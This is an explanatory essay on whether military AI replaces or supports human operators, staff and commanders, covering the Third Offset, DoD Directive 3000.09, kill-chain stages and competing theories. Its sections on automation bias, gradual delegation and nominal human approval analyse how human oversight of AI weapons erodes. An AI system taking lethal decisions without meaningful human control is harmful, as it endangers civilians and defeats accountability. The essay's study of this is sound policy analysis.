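# Is military AI replacing human operators and decision-makers, or supporting them?

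## What counts as replacing people and what counts as supporting them

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work armed forces used to rely on people to do, such as sorting drone footage, ranking possible targets, proposing plans and steering weapons. Defence officials mostly present it as support for the people who fight and command, while critics say much of it replaces them. Both can be right about the same system, since it may support a general by replacing a roomful of analysts. The dispute is therefore partly about facts and partly about what "support" and "replace" mean.

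### The Third Offset

The argument took its present form in 2015, when the US Defense Department was promoting its "Third Offset" strategy, begun the year before. In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces. The first, in the 1950s, used battlefield nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet armies. The second, from the 1970s, relied on precision-guided munitions. By 2015 China and Russia were catching up, and Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, proposed to regain the lead through AI and autonomy. At a forum that November, he called the approach "human-machine teaming" (Breaking Defense, 2015). Chess players already called such a pairing a centaur, and Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, used "centaur warfighting" to mean combining what people and machines each do best.

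The fullest account is a speech of December 2015, Work's *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). He listed five building blocks:

- learning machines, for finding warning signs in masses of data and for defence at speeds no human can match
- human-machine collaboration, in which machines help decision-makers decide better
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and head-up displays
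- combat teaming, in which people operate alongside unmanned systems, as Apache helicopter crews already did with the Gray Eagle drone
- networked semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack

Work's model was a 2005 chess contest in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. He said that the effort was meant to make people more effective in combat, and that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. He predicted that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they saw their own people as the weak link.

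Some of Work's examples do not fit this well. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if it will hit empty ground; the system, he said, "essentially takes over". He also mentioned a research programme to reduce cockpit crews and a plan for a single mission commander to direct a whole swarm of unmanned craft. These would let the remaining pilot and the mission commander do more, but the other crew member and the individual drone operators would lose their tasks. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) was more open about the loss of human control. Sadler, a Navy captain who favoured the strategy, counted among its advantages machines that engage targets at increasing speed, "which diminishes direct human control". He reported that the 2017 budget proposal included $18 billion for the strategy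 over five years, $3 billion of it for man-machine teaming.

Work kept to his position through 2016. In May he was still promising "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" (Defense One, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016), and at an Air Force conference that year he said the aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not to replace it (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Restoring the Asymmetry*). But according to September press reports of a survey of existing weapons, cited in Rosenzweig's *AI on the Battlefield* (2016), the US military was using AI more often to replace operators than to help them. The two claims are not directly comparable, because Work was talking about a commander's control over forces, while the survey covered what weapons do without an operator.

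### Machines that advise and machines that attack

Automation means giving a task to a machine that carries it out by fixed rules, such as a system that fires back at the source of incoming shells. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without instruction from someone else. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* treats autonomy as relative, a matter of "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it senses a fault has high autonomy for that function and perhaps none for any other. Diplomats use the word more narrowly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, those who debate autonomous weapons in Geneva are mainly concerned with future mobile platforms that seek, identify and attack targets by themselves, and less with existing automatic defences.

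*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision support system as a platform that processes data to assist decision-makers. Such a system has no weapon attached. Armed forces have had them since the 1970s, and the first were elaborate decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from data. They identify vehicles in images, combine reports from many sensors, and generate and rank courses of action. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so "AI" is too broad a category for a useful debate.

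The usual definitions for weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the meaning is the same because the newer version defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon differs in that an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets, and the weapon engages only those. It can still do a great deal on its own, including tracking potential targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in.

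Academic writers prefer to describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the machine can carry it out. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine, and a person out of the loop can do neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The directive still classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

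The term "human-machine teaming" can describe any of these categories, so it does not show whose tasks a machine has taken over. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that the term should cover decision support software as well as robots. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor because he thinks it misleads users about what a machine can do, and he prefers to call these systems "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the term but conceded that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate and that a team need not share authority equally.

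### Operators, staff and decision-makers

Military AI can replace or support three kinds of people. Operators run weapons or sensors. Staff, including intelligence analysts and planners, work out what is out there and what to do about it. Decision-makers authorise force. A single system can replace people in one group while supporting those in another.

In September 2021, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall announced that his service had used AI algorithms in a live targeting operation for the first time. The Atlantic Council quotes his hope that they would "significantly reduce the manpower-intensive tasks of manually identifying targets" and speed up decisions. If that worked as intended, software took over much of a task that staff had done, and the commander got an answer sooner. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, changed the operator's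 work instead. According to Just Security, a person still flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

AI can also take over people's judgement even if everyone keeps their job. A pilot may fly the aircraft and release the bomb exactly as before, while the commander who ordered the strike accepted a target from an AI-generated list with no basis for accepting or refusing it.

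### One strike, three ways

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides a strike into six steps, commonly known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The whole sequence can be quick even without modern AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. A report placed Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city at about 2 p.m., commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and the bomber had struck by 3 p.m.

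The table shows how an attack on an enemy air-defence radar on a truck would proceed under three arrangements. The short descriptions of the first five steps draw on O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain®*.

| Step | People do everything | With a decision support system | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find: identify a possible target | Analysts study signals and images and notice the radar | Software scans the feeds and flags a likely radar; an analyst confirms or rejects it | Staff judge that enemy radars are active in an area; after launch, the weapon searches for one |
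| Fix: locate it in space and time | Analysts point more sensors at it and work out its position | Software combines sensor data into a position; an analyst checks it | The weapon locates the source of the signal |
| Track: keep watch on it | Sensor operators follow the truck | Software follows the truck and alerts an operator if it moves | The weapon follows the signal |
| Target: choose a means of attack, weigh the risks, decide | Staff propose an aircraft and bomb and estimate the harm to civilians; a commander approves | Software ranks the options; staff check them; a commander approves or refuses | A commander has approved a type of target, an area and a period before launch; the weapon selects the individual radar |
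| Engage: carry out the attack | Aircrew release the bomb | Aircrew release the bomb | The weapon dives on the radar without a further order |
| Assess: establish the result | Analysts study new images and advise on a second strike | Software compares images from before and after; an analyst judges the damage | The weapon has destroyed itself; analysts look for the result with other sensors |

Even in the first arrangement, no one person makes "the decision". Under US Air Force doctrine, a commander approves planned missions and then passes the authority to engage to the crews who fly them. A separate staff division handles targets that turn up unexpectedly. Before attacking one of these, people must positively identify it and check that the attack still serves the commander's aims and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under Department of Defense joint doctrine (2018),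 the assessment after an attack covers damage to the target, how well the munition worked and any collateral damage, and includes advice on whether to attack again.

Decision-support software leaves the formal roles of the commander and the aircrew unchanged. It changes the analyst's job most, from searching for targets to checking the sites the software flags. If the software flags sites faster than analysts can check them, the commander may be approving a target that no person has examined, and the paperwork would be identical to that of a careful strike.

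With an autonomous weapon, people still make a decision, but earlier and in more general terms. For example, they choose a class of radar in a given area, and the weapon picks which one to hit. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters on its own from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon's directive states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group" of the kind an operator can select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The distinction is less clear when targets move. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack them one by one based on the original selection.

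### A test for replacement

The presence of a person somewhere in the sequence is weak evidence of human control. Roff and Moyes (2016) made this point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to UN talks. They began from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. In their account, control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the aim and the setting, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the outcome.

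Boardman and Butcher drew up a similar list for a NATO working group whose conclusions the National Academies committee reports. The person must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and some ability to predict the system's behaviour.

A workable test of these conditions is to compare what people did before the system arrived with what they do now, and to check whether they have the time, information and authority to change the result. If they do, the system supports them, however much of the work it does. If nobody does, the system has replaced people at that task, and any remaining signature or click is nominal approval. The answer can differ for operators, staff and decision-makers, so each group needs a separate check.

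The comparison with earlier practice matters because some machines do a job that people could only do badly or late. In his 2015 speech, Work said that when an electronic-warfare aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, the pilot flew home, and specialists studied the signal and later produced a countermeasure. Two research programmes aimed to have a learning machine produce the response during the flight. Such a machine would take a task from the specialists, but it would also give the pilot a defence that no specialist could have supplied in time.

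Technical specifications cannot settle the question about time, information and authority. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks. The company has advertised them with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the person in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 is harder to classify. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator fully performs its strike missions. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described its possible use against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes that conclusion. Resolving the dispute would require knowing what the people who launched the drones had selected beforehand, which is much harder to establish than what the drone can do.

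The test also has no fixed threshold. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they regard the question of how much control is enough as a political choice. But they insist that human judgement must apply to each attack, at the tactical level, so a general's order to begin a campaign does not count. The law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. This may be the most important uncertainty for the radar-hunting weapon. A commander who releases it over a few square kilometres for ten minutes, with good intelligence on what is there, can foresee fairly well what it will strike, but would largely be guessing if they released it over a whole province for a day.

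## What theory predicts: when machines take over and when they need people

Theories of military AI disagree about where people will still have the time, information and authority to change a result. Those who expect AI to support people draw mainly on economics and experience with earlier machines, while those who expect it to replace them point to pressures that armed forces face whether or not they want people in charge. Both sets of predictions could be tested against budgets, staffing and wartime practice.

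### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Lindsay is a political scientist. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), explains the reasoning step by step.

They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting where it will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much danger to civilians destroying that tank would justify. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. Someone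 has to decide what to do about each prediction, so cheaper prediction should increase the need for judgement.

More judgement does not always require more people. If someone can spell out in advance what to do in each case, one act of judgement covers thousands of cases and a machine can handle them. Some medical diagnoses work this way, because the diagnosis dictates the treatment. With diabetes or depression the right treatment varies from patient to patient, so a doctor must decide each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how hard the judgement is and how much reliable data exists:

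| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The theory therefore predicts full automation of many tasks in logistics and administration. Its conclusion about war depends on a further claim, that combat mostly lacks good data and clear goals. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) explains why it might. Commercial AI developed with abundant data, constant practice and enforceable rules, whereas wars are rare and anarchic. An enemy also has good reason to change the problem once a machine has learned to solve it, by adopting new tactics or feeding the machine false data.

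Earlier automation offers some support for this theory. Industrial machines took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital networks later did the same for collecting and passing on information. According to Goldfarb and Lindsay, people mostly shifted to other tasks. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but choosing the targets required more complex command, with larger headquarters and better-educated staff. They expect AI to continue this trend until a corporal has to understand local politics and also reprogram a faulty system.

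Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that the setting often makes judgement in combat easy. In a particular area, every enemy submarine or tank may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can distinguish them from civilian objects. A commander can then make the judgement once for all of them. Ramos (2026) draws a similar boundary in *We Shot the Wrong People*, although he is arguing for human judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and in 2009 he authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Information from his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team had all supported the same conclusion. He thinks software that flagged contradictions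 might have helped, but he would not have let it make the decision.

It is also unclear how much people add in planning, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to work together. In a US Air Force test that Breaking Defense covered in January 2026, AI tools did better than human planners. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. A colonel cautioned that the scenario was deliberately complex and unfamiliar to the participants.

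The need for judgement can also rise without anyone meeting it. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day checking targets that software proposes. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, the reviewers can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it proposes 10,000, they can spend about 86 seconds on each, which may be plenty for a tank in an open field but far too little to work out who is inside a house. Restoring the original review time would take 200 reviewers. The economic argument implies that the extra 180 would be valuable, but it doesn't imply that anyone will hire them.

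### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, argues that machines beat people on speed, precision and repetitive work but are "brittle", often failing badly outside the conditions their programmers planned for. People are slower but cope better with surprises. A "centaur" team of people and machines should therefore outperform either one alone, provided its human members know when the machine is likely to fail. Scharre considers the choice between humans and automation a false one for this reason, but he still expected some military jobs to disappear and one pilot to direct several aircraft.

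According to Sparrow and Henschke, Scharre's military model is C-RAM, a radar-directed gun that the US has used since 2010 to shoot down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can find and destroy them without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of firing on friendly forces. The gun provides speed, and the operator may know about a friendly helicopter that the radar has misidentified.

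Scharre's other model was centaur chess, which Garry Kasparov founded after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. In November 2015 Scharre wrote that human-machine teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well". In the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023), he conceded the point about chess, saying that programs had become so good that a human partner added nothing and "just gets in the way". Kasparov now compares the person to a shepherd, who chooses the right program for a job and leaves it to work. Scharre's 2015 article had made an exception for major advances in neural networks, which have since happened.

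Chess suggests that a human-machine team's advantage over a machine can be temporary. It does not settle what will happen in combat, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. In the podcast, Scharre separated the question of who performs better, which is all the centaur argument covers, from the question of which tasks people should keep even if machines perform them better.

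Sparrow and Henschke accept that people and machines will fight in teams, but they doubt that people will lead them. They call a team led by a machine a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, in contrast to a centaur, which is a team led by a person. AI is progressing faster at planning than robots are at crossing rubble or handling objects, so it is often easier to automate the manager than the labourer. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses which items workers should fetch and directs them to each one. Sparrow and Henschke expect AI on a warship to be able to choose routes, control air defences and rank targets while people load the weapons and service the engines. They also see an ethical case for putting machines in charge, since faster coordination could prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive.

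Whether a person or an AI leads depends partly on the level of command. An AI might give orders to a platoon while carrying out a plan that a general chose. Sparrow said in the podcast that he expects people to stay in charge of war at some level.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses the history of increasingly capable weapons to argue that military AI supports people rather than replacing them. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight calculated when to release a bomb. Vietnam-era crews marked targets with a laser, and guidance kits from the late 1990s needed only coordinates. With the target-recognition systems now in development, an operator defines a set of targets and an area. The machine took over more of the work at each step, but people still decided how to use it. Kahn concludes that even the most autonomous systems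 mostly operate as human-machine teams.

Kahn does not think that putting a human in the loop makes such systems safe. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. Kahn thinks the main danger is automation bias, which experimenters have studied directly, and that a rule requiring a human operator does little to prevent it.

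The catapult example also shows how loosely the word "team" can be used, because for those few seconds the computer has all but replaced the pilot, with good reason. Almost any system would fit Kahn's description, since somebody always designs, launches or maintains it. Kahn also claims that, if all goes well, automation frees people to spend more time on higher-level choices, including compliance with the law of war. That claim is easier to test, because researchers could check records of what staff do with the time they save.

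### Speed, jamming and staff shortages

One argument for replacing operators is speed. If one side's machine can act before the other side's operator can react, waiting for the operator means losing. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* quotes Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, as saying in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He accepted that people could supervise the AI but said they would lose if they tried to intervene. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* applies the same reasoning to cyber operations, where an enemy's AI might exploit a flaw in minutes while the defender's proposed fix waits for human review. It adds that technology can complete the whole kill chain, so keeping people in it is now a choice rather than a technical necessity.

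This argument only covers decisions whose timing the enemy controls. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, but a decision about striking a building can usually wait until tomorrow. A staff that spends 20 seconds on that decision has made a choice about its workload. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what people can manage, but that this could take several decades.

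Armed forces can also keep people involved when there are only seconds to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* considers a mandatory five-second pause before a weapon fires. The advocacy group concedes that the pause could give an advantage to rivals without such a rule, but points out that US systems already work with delays from slow connections and limited computing power. The Navy's Aegis missile defence goes from detection to engagement in seconds, under supervisors who can override it. Aegis is good evidence that armed forces will keep someone at the console, but weaker evidence that this person can improve the result, since a few seconds may be enough to override the system but not to find out whether it is wrong.

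Jamming can cut the video and control links that a distant operator needs to approve an attack. The armed force must then either give up on the weapon or let it finish the attack alone. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode notes reports that Ukraine has used munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. If this reasoning is right, autonomy will spread first in weapons that must cross heavily jammed areas, and a cable or a more reliable link would reduce the demand for it.

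If long-range communications fail, people can still make the decisions by moving closer or deciding earlier. Scharre expected armed forces to keep people near the fighting for this reason, though it puts them in danger. Deciding earlier works if the launch order is narrow enough and the situation does not change, but if the truck a weapon is hunting pulls up beside a hospital, nobody can call the weapon back. The risk probably also depends on how limited the task is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats autonomy itself as less urgent than the use of modern AI, which covers a wider range of operations than older, more tightly bounded autonomous systems did.

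According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, many policymakers assume that automated systems could replace soldiers. An armed force that cannot recruit enough pilots has a reason to let one person direct several drones. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation will save fewer personnel than it seems, because the force will need more people to manage data, repair software and make difficult judgements. The two views could both be right if automation eased a shortage of pilots but created a shortage of data specialists.

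### Kendall, Work and the rivals' choice

Kendall was already making a version of this case by August 2016, when he was the Pentagon's top weapons buyer. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports his speech to an Army conference. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. Kendall feared that rivals who cared less about killing civilians would automate firing back, and that the US would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not do the same.

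Robert Work, then Kendall's superior, believed that humans working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall granted that this might be true for the moment but wondered how long it would last.

The two men's predictions were compatible in the short run. Work's prediction was about performance and would fail if machines alone began to make better decisions. Kendall argued that competition could push the US to delegate decisions to machines even if it disliked the results. A Pentagon spokesman quickly clarified after the speech that Kendall was not advocating a change of policy.

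Army leaders objected on moral grounds, but General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, also made a practical point. He said an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the barrel, and nobody can stop it if a school bus drives into its path. Armies therefore check for civilians and consider the weapon's accuracy before they fire. He thought the same process could govern weapons with ten times as much autonomy. The comparison is less reassuring for weapons that search, because they can pick a target that nobody has seen, while a shell lands near a point that someone chose. Kendall raised this case himself, asking whether a missile that scans a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle is still under meaningful human control.

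If delegating to machines gives each of two rivals an advantage whatever the other does, both will delegate, even if both would have preferred that neither did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But delegating may not give that advantage. If a machine without human checks shoots its own side's troops or falls for cheap decoys, a rival that relies on it is making a mistake, and so is anyone who copies that rival. A race could still start, because commanders may feel forced to adopt AI by what they merely think the enemy is doing, as Sparrow said in the U.S. Army War College podcast.

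Kendall's reasons have changed. In 2016 he stressed the ruthlessness of rivals, and in 2023 the lack of time. By July 2026, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), his argument was about quality. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", provided the armed forces had tested it enough to be confident in it and had trained its operators. He had flown in an F-16 whose AI, he said, matched the experienced pilot of another aircraft in a mock fight, and he could easily imagine AI being perfect at shooting pop-up targets on a rifle range. Both examples have clear goals and good data, the conditions under which Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect machines to outperform people, so they are little evidence of how AI would handle a case like the child by the road.

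### Delegation by degrees

Replacement could also happen without anyone choosing it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a paper from the US National Defense University, describes how. At first, software collects data and makes recommendations, and people visibly make the decisions. The software then begins to filter and rank what people see, which narrows their options before they start thinking. As it proves fast and reliable, they question it less and become its supervisors. In the end, most of the human influence lies with those who designed and authorised the software, even if the official procedure has not changed.

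A formula shows how much this can matter. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its outputs that people accept unchecked, and *c* the share of errors that they catch when they do check. An error gets through if nobody checks it, or if someone checks it and misses it, so the share of outputs that are errors and get through is:

*e* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)]

In a hypothetical case, a machine is wrong 10% of the time and a proper check catches 80% of its errors. If people check every output, 20 errors get through per 1,000 outputs. If they accept 90% of outputs unchecked, 92 get through, even though a person still approves every output.

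The headquarters with 20 reviewers could easily end up there. If it receives 10,000 proposals a day and its staff spend 14.4 minutes on each one they examine, they will examine 1,000 and approve the other 90% without examining them. A quick look at all 10,000 would let fewer errors through if it caught more than 8% of them.

Delegation can also be reasonable. If engineers cut the machine's error rate from 10% to 2%, then even if 90% of its outputs go unchecked, only 1.84% are errors that get through, slightly fewer than when people checked everything the worse machine produced. But it is hard to know that the error rate is really 2%. People who stop checking outputs also stop measuring how often they are wrong, and Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may judge a strike's effects through the same data system that recommended it. The formula also favors the machine by treating all errors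 as equally bad. An error no human would make, such as mistaking a school for a barracks, may do much more harm than the average one.

These outcomes depend partly on what designers and armed forces choose. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton argues that designers can deliberately give more weight to the person or to the machine. Kahn adds that armed forces have unusual power over their users, through testing, training and doctrine. If they use that power, users can be expected to trust a machine according to its measured accuracy and to check it more when conditions change. Otherwise, users can be expected to check it less as they become familiar with it, even if it has not improved.

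### Is the choice a false one?

A June 2025 post from the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, argues that it is a mistake to ask whether AI will replace or support people, because new military technology mostly replaces old technology. Tanks replaced horses, while cavalrymen learned to drive tanks and took on more varied work. Soldiers still carry about 45 kilograms, as Roman legionaries did, because each improvement in equipment has brought new responsibilities. On this view, AI will add to what soldiers can do, for example by letting them train in a huge variety of simulated situations.

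The history is a reason not to predict that armies will empty out. But it concerns occupations, and machines can replace people one task at a time. The cavalryman kept his job because a tank needed someone to drive it and choose its targets. The analogy fails if the new machine does both. Sparrow also said in the podcast that nobody sells AI to professionals by promising to put them out of work. Vendors promise to take over the routine tasks and leave the interesting ones, so we would expect them to talk about augmentation whether or not AI was going to replace people.

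### What each reading predicts

| | If AI mainly supports people | If AI mainly replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Spending on training, testing, data quality and communications grows along with spending on AI; contracts require ways to inspect and reject its outputs | Money goes to weapons that can finish an attack without a link, and to software that promises speed or fewer staff; review gets little |
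| Staffing | Headquarters stay large, and staff need more education; review teams grow with the number of proposals | Posts disappear, or the same staff handle many times more proposals |
| Use | People spend longer on hard cases and reject bad proposals; autonomy stays within narrow, well-understood settings | Review time shrinks as volume rises; people approve in bulk, or the approval step disappears when links fail or an enemy speeds up |

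Many findings would be consistent with both replacement and support. A smaller crew might mean that a machine has replaced operators, or that it has freed them for work that only people can do. Headcount could also stay constant while machines take over the planning and leave people the physical work, as in the minotaur arrangement. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers approve the software's proposals without checking them properly, or that the software is accurate and careful reviewers find little to reject. An armed force could tell which by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch under a normal workload.

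## What official policies promise about human judgement

Policy documents show what governments say they intend and which limits they have accepted in writing, but not how crews or headquarters behave once they have the weapon or software. The documents still matter because a rule can guarantee that people have the time, information and authority to exercise judgement, or leave those conditions to commanders. Most official texts promise that people will exercise judgement over the use of force, but very few promise that a person will approve each strike. This difference has confused both officials and their critics.

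### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the central American text and the source of the usual definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its main rule requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires people who authorise or operate them to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Neither rule requires a person to approve each strike.

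The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it "a flexible term" and says the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The *Defense Primer* explains that the rule requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into a chosen area for a chosen period has arguably made all four of those decisions. The directive offers no scale for measuring judgement, so the officials who assess the weapon decide whether that is enough.

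The directive is more concrete about information and authority. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the period and area the commander intended; otherwise it must break off or request more input. Training must cover what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The directive covers time in much less detail. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop it before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum period for considering a target and no maximum number of targets per person.

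People have often thought the directive stricter than it is. Kahn (2023) recounts in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although it restricted neither their development nor their use. Some leaders inside the department similarly mistook the review process for a barrier to building autonomous systems at all.

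Confusion persists over whether the directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Two months earlier the Congressional Research Service (2026) had written that the directive's judgement requirement does not mean that a human is in the loop. According to an article in War on the Rocks, officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American policy requirement "that doesn't even exist". The official may have described current American practice correctly, but the department could change that practice without changing the directive.

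### The senior review and its exceptions

The directive's strongest safeguard is that top officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, on top of ordinary testing and legal review. Only a few defensive and non-lethal roles are exempt. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must both approve, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and all three must approve again. The first review checks that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgement, and the second checks that the controls, doctrine and training have been shown to do so. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon against different targets, the process starts over.

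Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations, again against objects only
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects

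The second exemption suits missile defence. The third was new in 2023, and its limits are less clear. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without senior approval. A tank counts as an object, but it usually has people inside. The 2023 revision also let a weapon defend a base over a network from another location. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network failed, there might be nobody on site to stop a weapon that fired in error.

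The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A weapon with a waiver must still allow appropriate human judgement, but it does not need the two approvals, so the three senior officials do not have to verify that it does. The armed services must still conduct their own legal review. Early experiments do not need the senior officials' review either. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, when laboratories and field units try out prototypes.

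It is not clear how often the review has taken place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers the review, or the department had waived the requirement for those that did. When campaigners asked in January 2023, the department would no longer answer, saying it could not comment on specific weapons. An unnamed senior official later told DefenseScoop at a conference, "We have started that process," and suggested that the details were classified. That could mean that a weapon was under review, or only that the new procedures were in operation. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes a spokesperson repeating in September that the department could not comment on specific weapons.

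The 2019 statement is therefore poor evidence about 2026. According to Just Security, the directive can naturally be read to mean that the US does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and there are no reports to the contrary, but the department has never directly said that it has none in use.

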